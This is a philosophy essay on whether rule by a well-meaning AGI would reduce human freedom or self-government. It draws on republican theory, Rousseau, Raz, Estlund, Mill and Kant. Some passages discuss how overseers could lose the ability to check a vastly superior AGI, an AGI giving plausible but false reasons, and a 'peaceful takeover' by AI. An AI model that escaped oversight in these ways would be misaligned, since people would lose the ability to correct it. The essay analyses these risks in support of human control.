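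Luck concludes that if a superintelligence is bad, this won't be because it reduces freedom, provided that it is the right kind of agent. He also says that developing one may well be very bad, and that he isn't particularly confident it would try to optimise human freedom. But the question here is about a well-meaning AGI, so his reply is relevant even if those doubts are justified. He treats domination as a serious harm that good enough results can outweigh, and a continuity theorist can accept that without disputing Pettit's account of what domination is.

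### How likely is the interference?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer make a more basic objection. They hold that other people reduce someone's freedom by preventing them from doing things. As *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* explains, they think a power to interfere reduces a person's overall freedom now according to how likely it is to be used later. On this view, a master who will almost certainly leave a slave alone takes away very little of the slave's freedom, though the relationship may be wrong for other reasons.

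Suppose a state blocks a given choice with probability 0.05 and an AGI blocks it with probability 0.001. The AGI's subject is freer than the state's citizen by the probability measure, with a 0.999 chance of being able to act on the choice rather than 0.95. A republican would deny this if only the citizen can contest the decisions of the power they live under.

It helps to split each probability in two. Suppose officials would like to block the choice half the time, but courts, newspapers and voters stop them nine times out of ten. The AGI hardly ever wants to block it, but nothing could stop it if it did:

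| | Chance that the ruler wants to block the choice | Chance of succeeding if it wants to | Chance that it blocks the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| AGI | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |

Carter and Kramer care about the last column, the product of the other two. Republicans care mainly about the middle one. Lovett and Pettit deny that republicans neglect probability. They want protections that make interference as unlikely as possible in each case where a powerful party wants to interfere, however rare such cases are. By this measure, the citizen has 90 percent protection and the AGI's subject has none.

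Making the AGI kinder lowers the first figure in its row but leaves the second at 1. This is the clearest sense in which the republican objection identifies a difference in kind. If only the last column matters, an unchecked AGI is one more risk to add up, a small one in this example, and premise 5 still holds. But if the middle column matters for its own sake, the state's power is compatible with freedom and the AGI's isn't, so a cap imposed by the AGI would lack part of what justifies an ordinary cap. The dispute between the continuity and discontinuity views therefore depends heavily on an older, more general dispute about freedom.

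Kramer's best-known example against Pettit is a gentle giant who could overpower everyone nearby but prefers to live alone. According to Simpson, Kramer thinks the giant dominates his neighbours without making them less free. Many people would agree, at least about the giant. An AGI coordinator would set quotas and collect fines every day, but it might resemble the giant in the matters it left alone.

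Pettit makes a good objection to measuring freedom by the probability of interference: if flattering the master makes him less likely to interfere, the measure seems to imply that flattery has made the slave freer. Carter and Kramer reply that freedom includes the freedom to do things in combination. Suppose a master blocks a choice with probability 0.05 if the slave flatters him and 0.6 if not. The slave then has a 0.95 chance of doing what he wants while flattering the master, but only a 0.4 chance of doing it without flattering him, and the measure records his loss of freedom in that lower figure.

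This reply works even better for a well-meaning AGI than for a human master, because flattery presumably wouldn't change the AGI's quotas, though some of Sparrow's anxious subjects might try it anyway. *Being Free, Feeling Free*, an article on race and gender, describes a similar case in which someone fears a violent attack in a society with the rule of law. If only likelihood matters, the fear is irrational because the risk is tiny. The article defends a revised republican theory under which this can still count as domination.

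According to Goldwater, the deeper disagreement is about what it means to be a slave. Carter and Kramer think that whether a slave is unfree depends on how likely interference is, while Pettit thinks a slave lacks the status of a free person by definition, even if nobody ever interferes. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* argues that neither account can explain the freedom people lose under domination.

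Even someone who accepts the probability measure has reason to be wary of an unchecked AGI. The example favours the AGI only because it assumes people know that its chance of interfering is 0.001, and nobody could be sure of that. Suppose there is a chance *q* that the AGI would actually block the choice nine times out of ten. The overall chance of interference is then 0.001(1 − *q*) + 0.9*q*, which exceeds the state's 0.05 once *q* is above about 5.5 percent. So people who are 94 percent sure that the AGI is well-meaning should still prefer the state on grounds of freedom alone.

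The figure of 0.001 could also describe two different rulers. One blocks each choice independently with that probability, while the other has a 1 in 1,000 chance of blocking every choice and otherwise blocks none. Someone who planned to make a thousand choices would have about a 37 percent chance of making them all under the first ruler and 99.9 percent under the second. By a measure that counts combinations of choices, people are therefore freer under the second ruler, though many people would find that ruler more frightening.

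### The neighbours could do it too

Simpson agrees that a kind master is still a master by Pettit's standards, but thinks those standards would make everyone unfree. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower the slave together, though none could alone. If one master wants to attack and the other two are kind, the slave depends on both of the others staying kind. If all three are kind, two would have to turn against the slave to put him in danger, but he still has reason to keep them happy, and only their good will protects him.

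Simpson describes a real-life case in which a young Dalit man, a member of one of the groups that the Indian caste system treats as untouchable, is pumping water at a village well that higher castes also use. He is strong, carries a knife and could defend himself against one attacker, but an angry Brahmin is looking for someone to help attack him. If every villager sincerely rejected caste, the man could pump water without thinking about danger. But only the villagers' convictions would have changed, and Pettit says that other people's good convictions aren't enough to make anyone free.

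The same is true wherever people live together, because some group of them could always gang up on any one person, even a president or general. Pettit can't easily deny that unorganised groups have such power, because his theory relies on the people's joint power to resist the state. No individual can start and win a revolution alone, so without that joint power nothing would stop the state from dominating everyone. But if people can jointly resist the state, they can also jointly crush one of their number. Sparrow's argument has the same problem, since he too treats overthrow as the ultimate check.

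Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, raise a related objection to another theory that counts merely possible constraints. They argue that if constraints make people unfree no matter how improbable they are, then unfreedom is everywhere.

The argument that a mob is less of a threat than a single master relies on the likelihood of interference, which is Carter and Kramer's measure. If each of Simpson's three masters has an independent 1 percent chance of turning cruel, the chance that at least two do is about 0.03 percent.

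Lovett and Pettit reject Simpson's argument and point out that nobody can have total protection. Pettit wrote in 1997 that non-domination "comes in degrees both of intensity and extent". Republicans can therefore compare a mob with an AGI without asking how often either wants to attack. A mob has to find enough members and act before the police arrive. The AGI in Sparrow's argument wouldn't need anyone's agreement and could interfere with every choice people make. Simpson replies that group violence is easier than people in stable countries realise, and that the police are themselves people who could join a mob.

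But if domination comes in degrees, a continuity theorist can describe the AGI's power as more of the domination people already face from their neighbours and governments. A republican can reply that the eyeball test sets a threshold, and that citizens of a decent state are above it while subjects of an unchecked AGI are far below. The threshold may be vague, but some cases can still fall clearly on either side of it, as they do with tallness.

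Simpson concludes that freedom has to be compatible with relying on other people's virtue. In his view, people with strong enough internal restraints don't threaten anyone's freedom, even if they have the power to interfere. He was writing about citizens, but if the same holds for machines, a reliably well-meaning AGI wouldn't make people unfree just by being powerful. He also remarks in passing that machines might one day protect people without anyone's will being involved, which no human protector can do.

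Neighbours who could gang up on someone today may need that person's help next week, whereas an AGI would not depend on the people who depended on it. This difference fits the philosopher Niko Kolodny's view, which Simpson finds convincing, that the real objection to having a kind master is the inferior status it involves. If Kolodny is right, Sparrow has found something wrong with living under an unchecked AGI, but it is a loss of equality rather than freedom. A critic could still call that loss a difference in kind without settling what freedom is.

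### Where the power comes from

Nobody seems to have answered Sparrow directly in 2025 or 2026, but two recent papers affect the scope of his argument. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) extends the worry to an AGI that looks like a well-designed administrator. It has a limited mandate, humans can legally suspend or dissolve it, and its authority expires unless they renew it, but it is far more capable than any human institution. Rost argues that it would still dominate people, because a legal power to override it is useless if nobody can use it effectively.

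Republican theorists usually respond to domination by reforming institutions, for instance by replacing officials or narrowing a mandate. Rost says this remedy "loses its target" if the gap in ability is the source of the domination. Legislators can change a central bank's mandate because they and their advisers can judge how well it is doing, but they might not know when to object to what a radically superior AGI does.

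Several safeguards could then fail at once. Suppose an institution has three independent checks that each miss an abuse one time in ten. All three miss it only one time in a thousand. But if all three depend on the same overseers understanding the AGI, and the overseers fail to understand it one time in ten, an abuse gets past every check one time in ten. Rost describes this as losing a background condition that kept the checks independent, not just as each check becoming harder to operate.

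A sceptic might say that Rost has built the result into his standards, since he takes them from democratic and republican theories that require rulers whom people can contest. He answers that the standards can't be rigged, because they give mixed results for existing institutions such as central banks and the European Commission. Those results show that the standards distinguish between human institutions, but not that Carter and Kramer are wrong about freedom. Anyone who shares their view could accept Rost's analysis and still ask how often the AGI would actually interfere.

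A system can also have great ability without having much power. A chess program can beat everyone in the world without being able to make anyone do anything. An AGI that calculated excellent quotas but had to ask national coastguards to enforce them would have little uncontrolled power unless it could manipulate the people it advised. Rost suggests having several AI systems check one another, which might help if they didn't all share the same faults and couldn't easily collude.

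Making the AGI obedient wouldn't remove the problem either. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out that an AI that does what its designers or users want gives them its power. A small group with a near-monopoly on such systems could take control of everyone else, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that anyone can be trusted with that much power. In Pettit's terms, people would then have human masters who used the AGI as their instrument.

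Citizens could try to use elections and courts to control whoever gave the AGI its orders. But their last resort has often depended on other people refusing to obey orders. In February 1917, soldiers in Petrograd fired on demonstrators under orders but mutinied the next day, and the tsar soon abdicated. An obedient AGI that did the soldiers' job wouldn't mutiny. Its designers could build it to refuse orders from a government that had cancelled elections, which might restore some of that protection. But an AGI that decided for itself when to refuse could also refuse a legitimate government, and citizens would again be relying on its judgement.

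## Whether people would still govern themselves

When a fishing town votes to cut its own catch, the skippers obey a rule they helped make. If an AGI ordered the same cut, they might trust it completely and not fear what it would do next, but they wouldn't have helped make the rule. According to this objection, that alone weakens the case for the AGI's rule, however good the rule is.

### Rousseau on handing over the will

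The classic form of this objection is in Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762). He held that people who are subject to laws ought to make those laws, and that they can't give this role away. In his words, "the power indeed may be transmitted, but not the will". A people can hire somebody to carry out its decisions, and it can agree with what one man wants today, but it can't sensibly promise to want whatever he wants tomorrow. He thought that a people dissolves itself if it promises simply to obey.

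Giving an AGI final authority would amount to promising to obey it. Rousseau thought that one man's will could always match the common interest only by chance. A continuity theorist can reply that an AGI's good intentions would come from careful engineering, not chance. Such engineering would reduce the risk of betrayal, but people who had promised to obey would still have stopped deciding anything together.

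Rousseau allowed more delegation than this suggests. He thought a law must be general, so it can create a privilege but can't name the person who gets it. Applying a law to particular cases is executive work, and in the chapter *Deputies or Representatives* he says the people can and should let others do that. Suppose people voted that total emissions must fall by 5 percent a year and that every emitter must buy allowances at auction. An AGI could run the auction, inspect the factories and fine the cheats, and Rousseau's citizens would still be governing themselves, but they wouldn't be if the AGI chose the 5 percent target.

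Rousseau imagined something like an AGI. He wrote that finding the best rules for a society would take a superior intelligence that saw all human passions and understood human nature but shared neither. But his "Legislator" could only draft laws, which the people then voted on. His examples were Lycurgus, who resigned the throne before he gave Sparta its laws, and the Greek towns, most of which had foreigners write theirs.

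The complaint that an AGI is not one of us seems to be mostly about who makes the final decision. People ruled by a colonial governor's decrees can make the same complaint about him, though he is as human as they are. A foreigner who drafts a constitution for voters to accept or reject doesn't take away their self-government, and neither would an AGI that did the same.

An AGI's nature might matter in one respect. Rousseau thought commitments bind people only because they are mutual, with each person accepting the conditions he imposes on everyone else. An AGI that set a fishing quota would never have to go without fish. An emissions cap would affect it, because its data centres would need electricity, but then it would be deciding how much of the allowance to keep for itself.

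Drafting can also be more powerful than it looks. Rousseau argued that the Legislator can't use force and that ordinary people can't follow his reasoning. Lawgivers therefore said that their laws came from the gods, which Rousseau called "persuading without convincing". If people approved every draft because the AGI had always been right before, they would be in much the same position as people who voted for laws they believed came from the gods.

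Hardly any government meets Rousseau's standard. He doubted that a people could keep its sovereignty unless its city was very small, and he said the English were free only while they were electing members of Parliament, and slaves as soon as they had finished. He held that any law the people hadn't ratified in person was void. By this standard, nobody in Europe is the author of the EU's emissions cap. A continuity theorist can therefore say that voters have very little authorship to lose, especially over global rules, which are written by officials whom elected governments appoint.

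On a weaker and more plausible version of his view, people govern themselves if they can jointly change the rules, even if somebody else drafts and passes them. The level test is about this power, so people could keep it under an AGI administrator but not under an AGI with final authority.

An AGI might even help people meet Rousseau's stricter standard. He admitted that Greek citizens had time for the assembly because slaves did their work, and wondered whether liberty depended on slavery. If machines did the work instead, everyone might have the time. But he also thought a state was effectively lost once its people stopped caring about its affairs, and they would have good reason to stop caring if an AGI ran things well.

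### Raz's service conception

Raz, whose account of autonomy puts so much weight on people directing their own lives, had a theory of authority that says very little about who makes the rules. He called it the service conception, because an authority's job is to serve the people it directs. He defended and modified it in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out its two conditions of legitimacy:

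- **The normal justification thesis.** People would do better at acting on the reasons that already apply to them if they tried to follow the authority's directives than if they tried to follow those reasons directly.
- **The independence condition.** The matter is one on which it is better to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself.

Placani's example is a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about water toys but wants the club to run well should follow the board, because it is in a better position to manage the marina. But if deciding about water toys were an important exercise of her autonomy, the independence condition might not be met. The board would then lack authority over her on this matter, even if its rule were excellent.

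Suppose a factory owner should emit no more than 60 tonnes, given the harm to others and the cost to her of cutting back. She might guess anything from 40 to 100, while the AGI would get within 2 tonnes of the right answer. The normal justification thesis therefore favours following the AGI. The independence condition is also met, because choosing their own emissions limit makes hardly anyone's life more their own. So on Raz's account the AGI could have authority to set the limit, though on Rousseau's it couldn't.

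This assumes that the owner's reasons include other people's interests. In the example with 100 parties, she gains 9.8 by emitting, and the others lose a total of 19.8. If only her own payoff counted, she would follow her reasons less well by obeying the AGI. Suppose instead that her own payoff has a weight of 1 and other people's losses should have a weight of *w*. She then has reason to emit only if 9.8 is greater than 19.8*w*, which means *w* is below about 0.49. The AGI's order therefore passes the test if a stranger's loss should matter to her at least about half as much as her own. On Raz's view, this applies even if she is selfish, because people can have reasons they don't believe they have.

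Under the thesis, a government can have authority over one person and not another. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz said that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, and that someone who has lived by a river all their life might not be subject to it on the river's care. An AGI that knew more than both of them about these subjects would remove both exceptions. The number of people who know enough about some subject to be exempt would fall from a fair number under a mediocre government to almost none under a superb one.

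Only the independence condition would then protect them. It would probably keep the AGI away from decisions about marriage, religion and children, even if the AGI could choose a better spouse for people than they could choose for themselves. But Raz stated the condition for individuals, and it is less clear what it implies for a country deciding how to divide its cuts between farmers and drivers. Perhaps it matters more that the country decides for itself than that it gets the best split. Placani argues that people may be unable to settle such questions, because the values of acting on the right reasons and of deciding for oneself may be incommensurable.

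Raz added that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects". An excellent AGI would therefore have no legitimate authority if people couldn't find out that it was excellent. They could learn much from its record, for instance by checking whether fish stocks recovered as it had predicted, but it would be much harder to check whether it had been fair to the fishers.

In *The Service Conception*, Kirby (2017) finds Raz inconsistent about whether people must also *believe* that an authority is legitimate. If they must, they can obey and still rely on their own judgement, because they use it to decide whom to obey. But then a government has no authority over people who mistakenly reject it. On this view, an AGI would have authority only over people who had good reason to trust it and did, much as a treaty binds only its signatories. The AGI might still be justified in stopping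 the doubters from hurting others, but it would be using force on them without authority over them.

Kirby reports that consent can "tip the balance" for a regime that falls just short of Raz's conditions, but can't generally justify one that would otherwise be illegitimate. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that Raz's normal justification thesis doesn't capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. If he is right, an AGI could satisfy the thesis and still lack the kind of legitimacy that an elected parliament has.

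### Being right and being in charge

Darwall (2011) objects in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that the benefits of obeying someone are "reasons of the wrong kind" for thinking they have authority. A driver would usually get home sooner by following her satnav, but she doesn't owe it obedience, and it would be strange for her to apologise to it after a wrong turn.

The philosopher David Estlund made a similar point about politics in *Democratic Authority* (2008): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund accepted that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about which ones are better, but he denied that this knowledge entitles them to rule. In his view, power over people needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise. Even if the best-educated citizens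 seemed to make better decisions, someone could reasonably suspect that they shared an unnoticed bias.

Estlund's reply to rule by the wise is strongest where a limit depends on a judgement about values. After a few decades of accurate forecasts, there might be little reason to doubt an AGI's predictions of fish stocks, but a herder could still reasonably doubt whether it had given his living the right weight against an islander's house. Most limits involve some such judgement, since even a fishing quota requires a choice between catching more fish now and having more later.

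Estlund thought that results mattered too. If fairness were all that mattered, he argued, people could settle political questions by tossing a coin. In his view, democracy has authority partly because it tends to do better than chance. A critic could ask whether it still does better than chance on global problems such as climate change. If it doesn't, voters might lose their authority over these problems, but the AGI wouldn't acquire it merely by doing better.

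In *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), Richard Arneson argued that people have a right to political power only to the extent that giving it to them produces the best results. A vote is a small share of power over other people's lives, and he thought nobody is entitled to such power for its own sake. On his view, if rule by an AGI led to much more just results than democracy, people would have no right to insist on democracy.

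I find Arneson's argument most persuasive where voters harm people who have no vote. A country that claims the right to set its own emissions also claims the right to decide how much of an island will flood. A worldwide vote would include the islanders but not anyone born in 2090, to whom "we made this rule ourselves" is a weak justification. The appeal to self-government is therefore weaker for emissions than for most other things people vote on, and an AGI might represent future generations better than any parliament has.

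But Arneson's argument favours an AGI with final authority only if it would get better results than an AGI that people could overrule. With an override, people could keep most of the benefits and correct mistakes the AGI had missed. They might also use the override badly, for example by voting down a cap because they didn't want to pay for it. On Arneson's view, the choice depends on which happens more often, and nobody has evidence about that for an AGI.

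### Central banks, courts and treaty bodies

People who object to being ruled by experts already let experts decide some very important things. In 1997 the British government gave the Bank of England the power to set interest rates. A committee of nine now sets them, and it can make mortgages more expensive just before an election without anyone's approval. Parliament could take the power back by passing a law.

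The government, not the committee, sets the inflation target, which is currently 2 percent. If inflation misses it by more than a percentage point, the governor must write a public letter to the chancellor explaining what went wrong and what the Bank is doing about it, as happened when inflation reached 11.1 percent in October 2022. The Bank also publishes how each committee member voted.

Courts have more independence, but people can overrule them too. In 1895 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax, and in 1913 Americans amended the Constitution to allow one. That took eighteen years, and most proposed amendments fail.

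Countries can also influence treaty bodies by choosing who sits on them. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) hears appeals in trade disputes, and all member countries must agree on each appointment to it. The United States objected to some of its rulings and blocked new appointments, and from December 2019 the body had too few members to hear new appeals. The power to appoint can therefore give countries a lot of control, though in this case one country used it to stop a body that most of the others wanted to keep.

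An AGI could preserve some of these controls more easily than others:

| What people keep | Where they have it now | Whether they could keep it under an AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Governments choose central bankers, judges and members of treaty bodies | They could appoint an AGI for a fixed term, if there were a credible alternative to it |
| Published reasons | Courts publish judgments, and the Bank of England publishes minutes | The AGI could publish reasons, but people would need to be able to check them |
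| Amendment | Legislatures change mandates, and constitutional amendments override courts | They could do this under a revocable mandate, but not if the AGI had final authority |

Appointment would probably change the most. Judges retire and central bankers serve fixed terms, so new people with new opinions replace them, whereas an AGI wouldn't retire. Governments could hold a competition to replace it every ten years, but a handful of companies might have built all the candidates. Those companies would then have much of the influence that governments have over a central bank today.

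Central bankers have mortgages and judges have to obey the laws they interpret, so both have some of the mutuality that Rousseau wanted. Central banks and courts also do fairly narrow jobs and can be compared with other institutions. If people gave one AGI the work of a central bank, a fisheries ministry and a climate court, each delegation might look ordinary by itself, but no comparable institution would be left to catch the AGI's mistakes.

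These cases support the continuity view for an AGI with limited powers. An AGI that had to meet targets set by a parliament, publish its reasons and compete for reappointment would be a lot like a central bank. The cases don't support the view for an AGI that chose its own targets, because the Bank of England can't choose its own.

### Reasons that people can check

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), legal scholar John Danaher doubted that people could keep enough control over decisions that depend on algorithms. He modelled his argument on Estlund's objection to rule by the wise, and held that legitimate public decisions come from procedures that people can take part in and understand. Algorithms may reach better decisions in ways nobody can follow. As officials rely on them more, citizens have less say because they can't challenge reasoning they don't understand.

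He considered resisting such systems and accommodating them, for instance by having humans review their decisions. He didn't expect either approach to work without people losing other things they value. Resistance means giving up better decisions. Human review does little if the reviewers can't follow the system's reasoning, because they will tend to approve everything or overrule the system more or less at random.

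In *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Legitimacy* (2022), Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari drew on a theory that democratic legitimacy requires the decisions of officials and judges to serve the aims of the democratic lawmaker, rest on reasons that fit those aims, and be accessible to the public. They argued that decisions based on machine learning fail these tests because they come from opaque statistical operations. They thought it mattered whether a system replaced decisions that used to come with accessible reasons, and whether the institutions around it made sure that somebody still gave reasons, so they did not conclude that governments should never use machine learning.

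Suppose a regulator cuts a factory's allowance from 60 tonnes to 45. If the regulator says that oxygen in the river has fallen below the legal minimum, the owner can measure the oxygen and appeal. But if it says only that a model scored the factory worse, it hasn't given her a reason she can check or dispute.

An AGI could easily write a clear letter about the river, but the letter might not describe what actually led to the decision. Human judges have this problem too, since nobody can see whether a judgment gives the real reason or just a respectable one. Appeal courts deal with it by examining the stated reasons and overturning the decision if those reasons don't support it. People could apply the same rule to an AGI. This is a good reply to the worry about opacity, but a very capable AGI could probably find a respectable reason for almost anything, so someone would also have to look for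 patterns across thousands of decisions, perhaps with the help of other AI systems.

An AGI with final authority could explain its decisions clearly, but people still wouldn't be governing themselves, because they would have no part in making those decisions. Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari describe a requirement that decisions serve the aims of a democratic lawmaker, and no such lawmaker would exist under an AGI with final authority.

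### The Green Leviathan

Coeckelbergh's *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty* (2021) asks whether people could save the climate without a ruler of this kind. The book opens with a story, which Ritter retells in *Freedom in the Age of Climate Change* (2022). An eco-terrorist leaves prison after twenty years and is delighted to find the world green again. Then he discovers that the whole world has become a prison, in which smart technologies control and manipulate everybody's behaviour.

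In his later article, Coeckelbergh compares the AI that runs such a world to the Grand Inquisitor in Dostoyevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. The Inquisitor thinks free will is a burden and that the Church does people a kindness by relieving them of it. A green Inquisitor would think people can't be trusted with the planet. Coeckelbergh calls the scenario science fiction but uses it to show a real dilemma. If people do as they like, the climate gets worse, and if an authority forces or nudges them to behave, they lose their freedom.

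Coeckelbergh thinks the dilemma seems inescapable partly because people define freedom too narrowly, as the absence of interference. He prefers a positive idea of freedom from the philosophers Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who ask what people are actually able to do, such as live a long life, live with others and take part in politics. By this measure, a cap that keeps an island above water can give the islanders more freedom than it takes from drivers.

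The continuity view can use this point, since it makes ordinary limits look even less like a sacrifice. But Nussbaum's list of central capabilities also includes taking part in politics. An AGI with final authority would reduce people's freedom by ending their part in making the rules, even if it never interfered with anything else they did. A continuity theorist might answer that longer lives would make up for this, but Nussbaum holds that people are entitled to a minimum of each capability and that more of one doesn't make up for too little of another. If she is right, losing all political control would meet the value test.

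Coeckelbergh wants gradual, democratic change instead, with rules that limit the people who do the most damage. He would let AI help in an advisory role, by showing who harms the environment and who suffers as a result. According to Ritter, Coeckelbergh also draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who saw democracy as a way for citizens to solve problems by experimenting together.

Coeckelbergh's case against authoritarian rule is stronger than his case that people can do without it. Ritter asks whether strong global democratic institutions are geopolitically possible, and the book gives no specific instructions for setting them up. If they are impossible, people would have to compare the Green Leviathan with a much hotter world, and Coeckelbergh's middle way would not be an option.

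### What people would have agreed to

An AGI might claim to be acting on people's will without asking them what they want. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI would act on these wishes where they converged. If everyone would support a strict emissions cap after thinking about it long enough, the AI could impose one now.

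Yudkowsky offered this as a goal for an AI, but it can also serve as a theory of consent. On that theory, nobody is imposing the cap on people against their will, because they would have agreed to it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to arguments of this form in the 1970s, saying that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If your friend would have lent you her car, you may have an excuse for taking it in an emergency when you can't reach her, but if she is standing next to you, you have to ask. Likewise, the AGI would have to ask people about the cap, because it can reach them.

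Estlund thought that people can have a duty to obey an authority even if they refuse to consent to it. In one of his examples, a flight attendant tells a passenger to help with the injured after a crash. Estlund argued that because it would be wrong for the passenger to refuse, he has a duty to obey whether he agrees or not. Someone could make the same argument for obeying an AGI that was the only way to prevent a climate catastrophe. At most, though, the example supports giving an AGI temporary power to deal with a particular emergency, because the flight attendant's authority covers only the rescue and ends when the ambulances arrive.

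Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, would rather find out what people want. They define the will of humanity as the considered preferences of every human being across all possible futures, and picture it as a table with a row for each person. Surveys and structured discussions, run with the help of AI, would fill in as much of the table as possible. They argue that powerful AI systems should aim at this will, because any other aim risks taking away people's power to choose their own future.

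Somebody still has to turn the table into a decision. Suppose 60 people slightly prefer a loose emissions cap, worth 1 to each of them, and 40 strongly prefer a strict one, worth 3 to each. The loose cap wins a majority vote, but the strict cap wins by 120 to 60 if we add up the values. Konya and colleagues take no firm position on which method is right. Choosing the method is a constitutional decision, like deciding who starts with which rights, and an AGI that made it alone could change the result without misreporting anyone's preferences.

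Rousseau would have recognised both proposals. He distinguished the "will of all", which is the sum of what people privately want, from the general will, which aims at the common interest. He thought the people always want what is good for them but don't always see what it is, which is quite close to Yudkowsky's idea. But Rousseau also said that nobody can be sure a proposal matches the general will until the people have voted on it freely. So he would have let a machine work out what people really want, but required a vote on its answer.

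In January 2026 the economist Jakub Growiec wrote that, by his intuition, humanity's extrapolated goals include not losing control. Even a peaceful takeover by an AI that seemed to treat people well could then turn out to be dystopian. If he is right, an AGI that faithfully carried out humanity's extrapolated volition would have to turn down final authority, because people would still not want it to have that authority after thinking the matter through.

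Growiec says he can't prove this, and his argument for it isn't very strong. He thinks people generally try to gain as much control as they can, because control helps them survive, gather resources and find better ways of doing things. But he also says people would seek these things whatever their final goals were. If people want control only for what it gets them, they might happily give it up to an AGI that reliably got them the same things. They already give up control on a small scale when they let a pilot fly the plane. Growiec himself suggests people would be ready to hand over control if they could prove beyond doubt that the AI's goals matched theirs and always would.

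## Whether the delegation could be undone

Critics of an AGI coordinator object that nobody could repeal its limits if it had final authority, and that nobody could move away from them if they covered the whole world. By contrast, passengers delegate control to a pilot only until the plane lands, and people can usually get out of ordinary limits. For example, they can vote to repeal a fishing quota or move somewhere without one.

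An AGI administrator with a revocable mandate seems to avoid at least the first problem, but people could lose the practical ability to dismiss it while keeping the legal right.

### Mill on selling oneself into slavery

In *On Liberty*, Mill defended the law's refusal to enforce a contract in which someone sells himself as a slave. He argued that the principle of freedom can't require that a person be free to give up his freedom. Mill generally wanted society to respect people's voluntary choices, because a person's choice is evidence that what he chooses is desirable to him, or at least endurable. But someone who sells himself gives up all future use of his liberty in a single act, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose. Once he can't leave, his staying no longer shows that the arrangement suits him.

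Mill didn't think his argument against selling oneself into slavery ruled out binding commitments. He wrote that life continually requires people to accept limits on their freedom, but not to give it up. An emissions cap is such a limit, while granting an AGI final authority looks more like giving up freedom. The comparison with slavery is imperfect, though. A slave loses control of his whole life, whereas people under a well-meaning AGI might lose only their collective self-government and still choose their jobs, spouses and religions as freely as before.

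Mill's point about evidence applies better to an AGI. If voters keep a fisheries ministry for thirty years when they could have abolished it, the ministry is probably doing a decent job, but thirty quiet years under an AGI they couldn't abolish would show very little. Krook makes a related point about the "happy slave". Defenders of slavery in the American South claimed that slaves were content, and Northerners remarked on how happy they looked singing in the fields. Krook quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. Even honest surveys run by an AGI could still mislead, because people who can't change their ruler have a strong reason to make their peace with it.

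A people also consists of individuals who disagree. If 60 percent of voters give an AGI permanent authority, they give up the other 40 percent's freedom as well as their own. Mill held that nobody should be free to do as he likes "in acting for another", and that contracts which violate the rights of third parties aren't binding. Ordinary majorities bind minorities too, but the losers can hope to win next time, which is a large part of why they accept the result.

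Later generations would have an even stronger complaint, since they would have had no vote. Mill complained that people talked as if a man's children were literally part of him, and he wanted the state to control parents' power over their children. A generation that permanently handed its descendants to an AGI would be making much the same mistake, treating them as part of itself.

If an AGI had final authority, later generations would inherit the decision to delegate without the power to respond to it. A continuity theorist can reply that every generation binds the next. Nobody chooses the constitution they are born under, Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish democracy, and the people who built the first nuclear power stations left waste that will be dangerous for thousands of years. But the German clause protects the power of later voters, and people who inherit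 nuclear waste can at least decide what to do with it.

Mill also gave a reason not to make commitments too easy to break. The Prussian writer Wilhelm von Humboldt thought that contracts for personal services should never bind anyone beyond a limited time, and that either spouse should be able to end a marriage just by saying so. Mill found this too simple, because someone who encourages another person to rely on a promise takes on obligations to them, and a married couple may also have obligations to their children. He thought these obligations should have little effect on the legal right to leave, but that they mattered greatly to whether leaving was right. Countries could take on such obligations too. If an island put off building a sea wall because the world had promised to let an AGI hold emissions down, the big emitters would wrong the islanders by dismissing the AGI and putting nothing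 in its place.

### Kant and the right to leave

Immanuel Kant thought that a single world ruler would be worse than a world of quarrelling states. In the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, part of a 1795 essay, he argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows. A "universal monarchy" would therefore become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He hoped that independent states would keep the peace by balancing one another and trading.

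The claim about territory is weak against an AGI, which could inspect a factory in Patagonia as easily as one next door. In *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, Fang reads Kant's real worry as being that a world state couldn't reform itself, which better technology doesn't refute so easily. Individual states improve when their people follow public affairs and criticise the government, but few people would stay interested in abstract laws made for the whole planet. Rivalry between states also gives even a selfish ruler a reason to leave people alone, because a strong state needs wealth, and trade and industry need some freedom. A world state would have no rivals, so its ruler would lack this reason.

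According to Fang, Pauline Kleingeld thinks Kant opposed only the creation of a world state by force. That objection wouldn't apply to an AGI that people had voted for. Fang replies that Kant was worried about what a world state would become, however it began. Good intentions wouldn't have reassured Kant either. He wrote that the greatest despotism thinkable is a paternalistic government, whose subjects wait for the ruler to judge how they should be happy.

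A well-meaning AGI wouldn't need rivals to keep it from being greedy, but without them it would lose the information they provide. Between 1949 and 1961, about 2.7 million people left East Germany for the West, and the government responded by building a wall. The departures were better evidence about the government than any official survey could have been.

Not everyone can leave their country. In 1748 the philosopher David Hume mocked the idea that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language freely chooses to stay in his. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and can get off only by jumping into the sea. A continuity theorist could say that a global AGI would take away an option most people never really had. But people who stay benefit when others can leave, much as customers who never change banks benefit from those who do.

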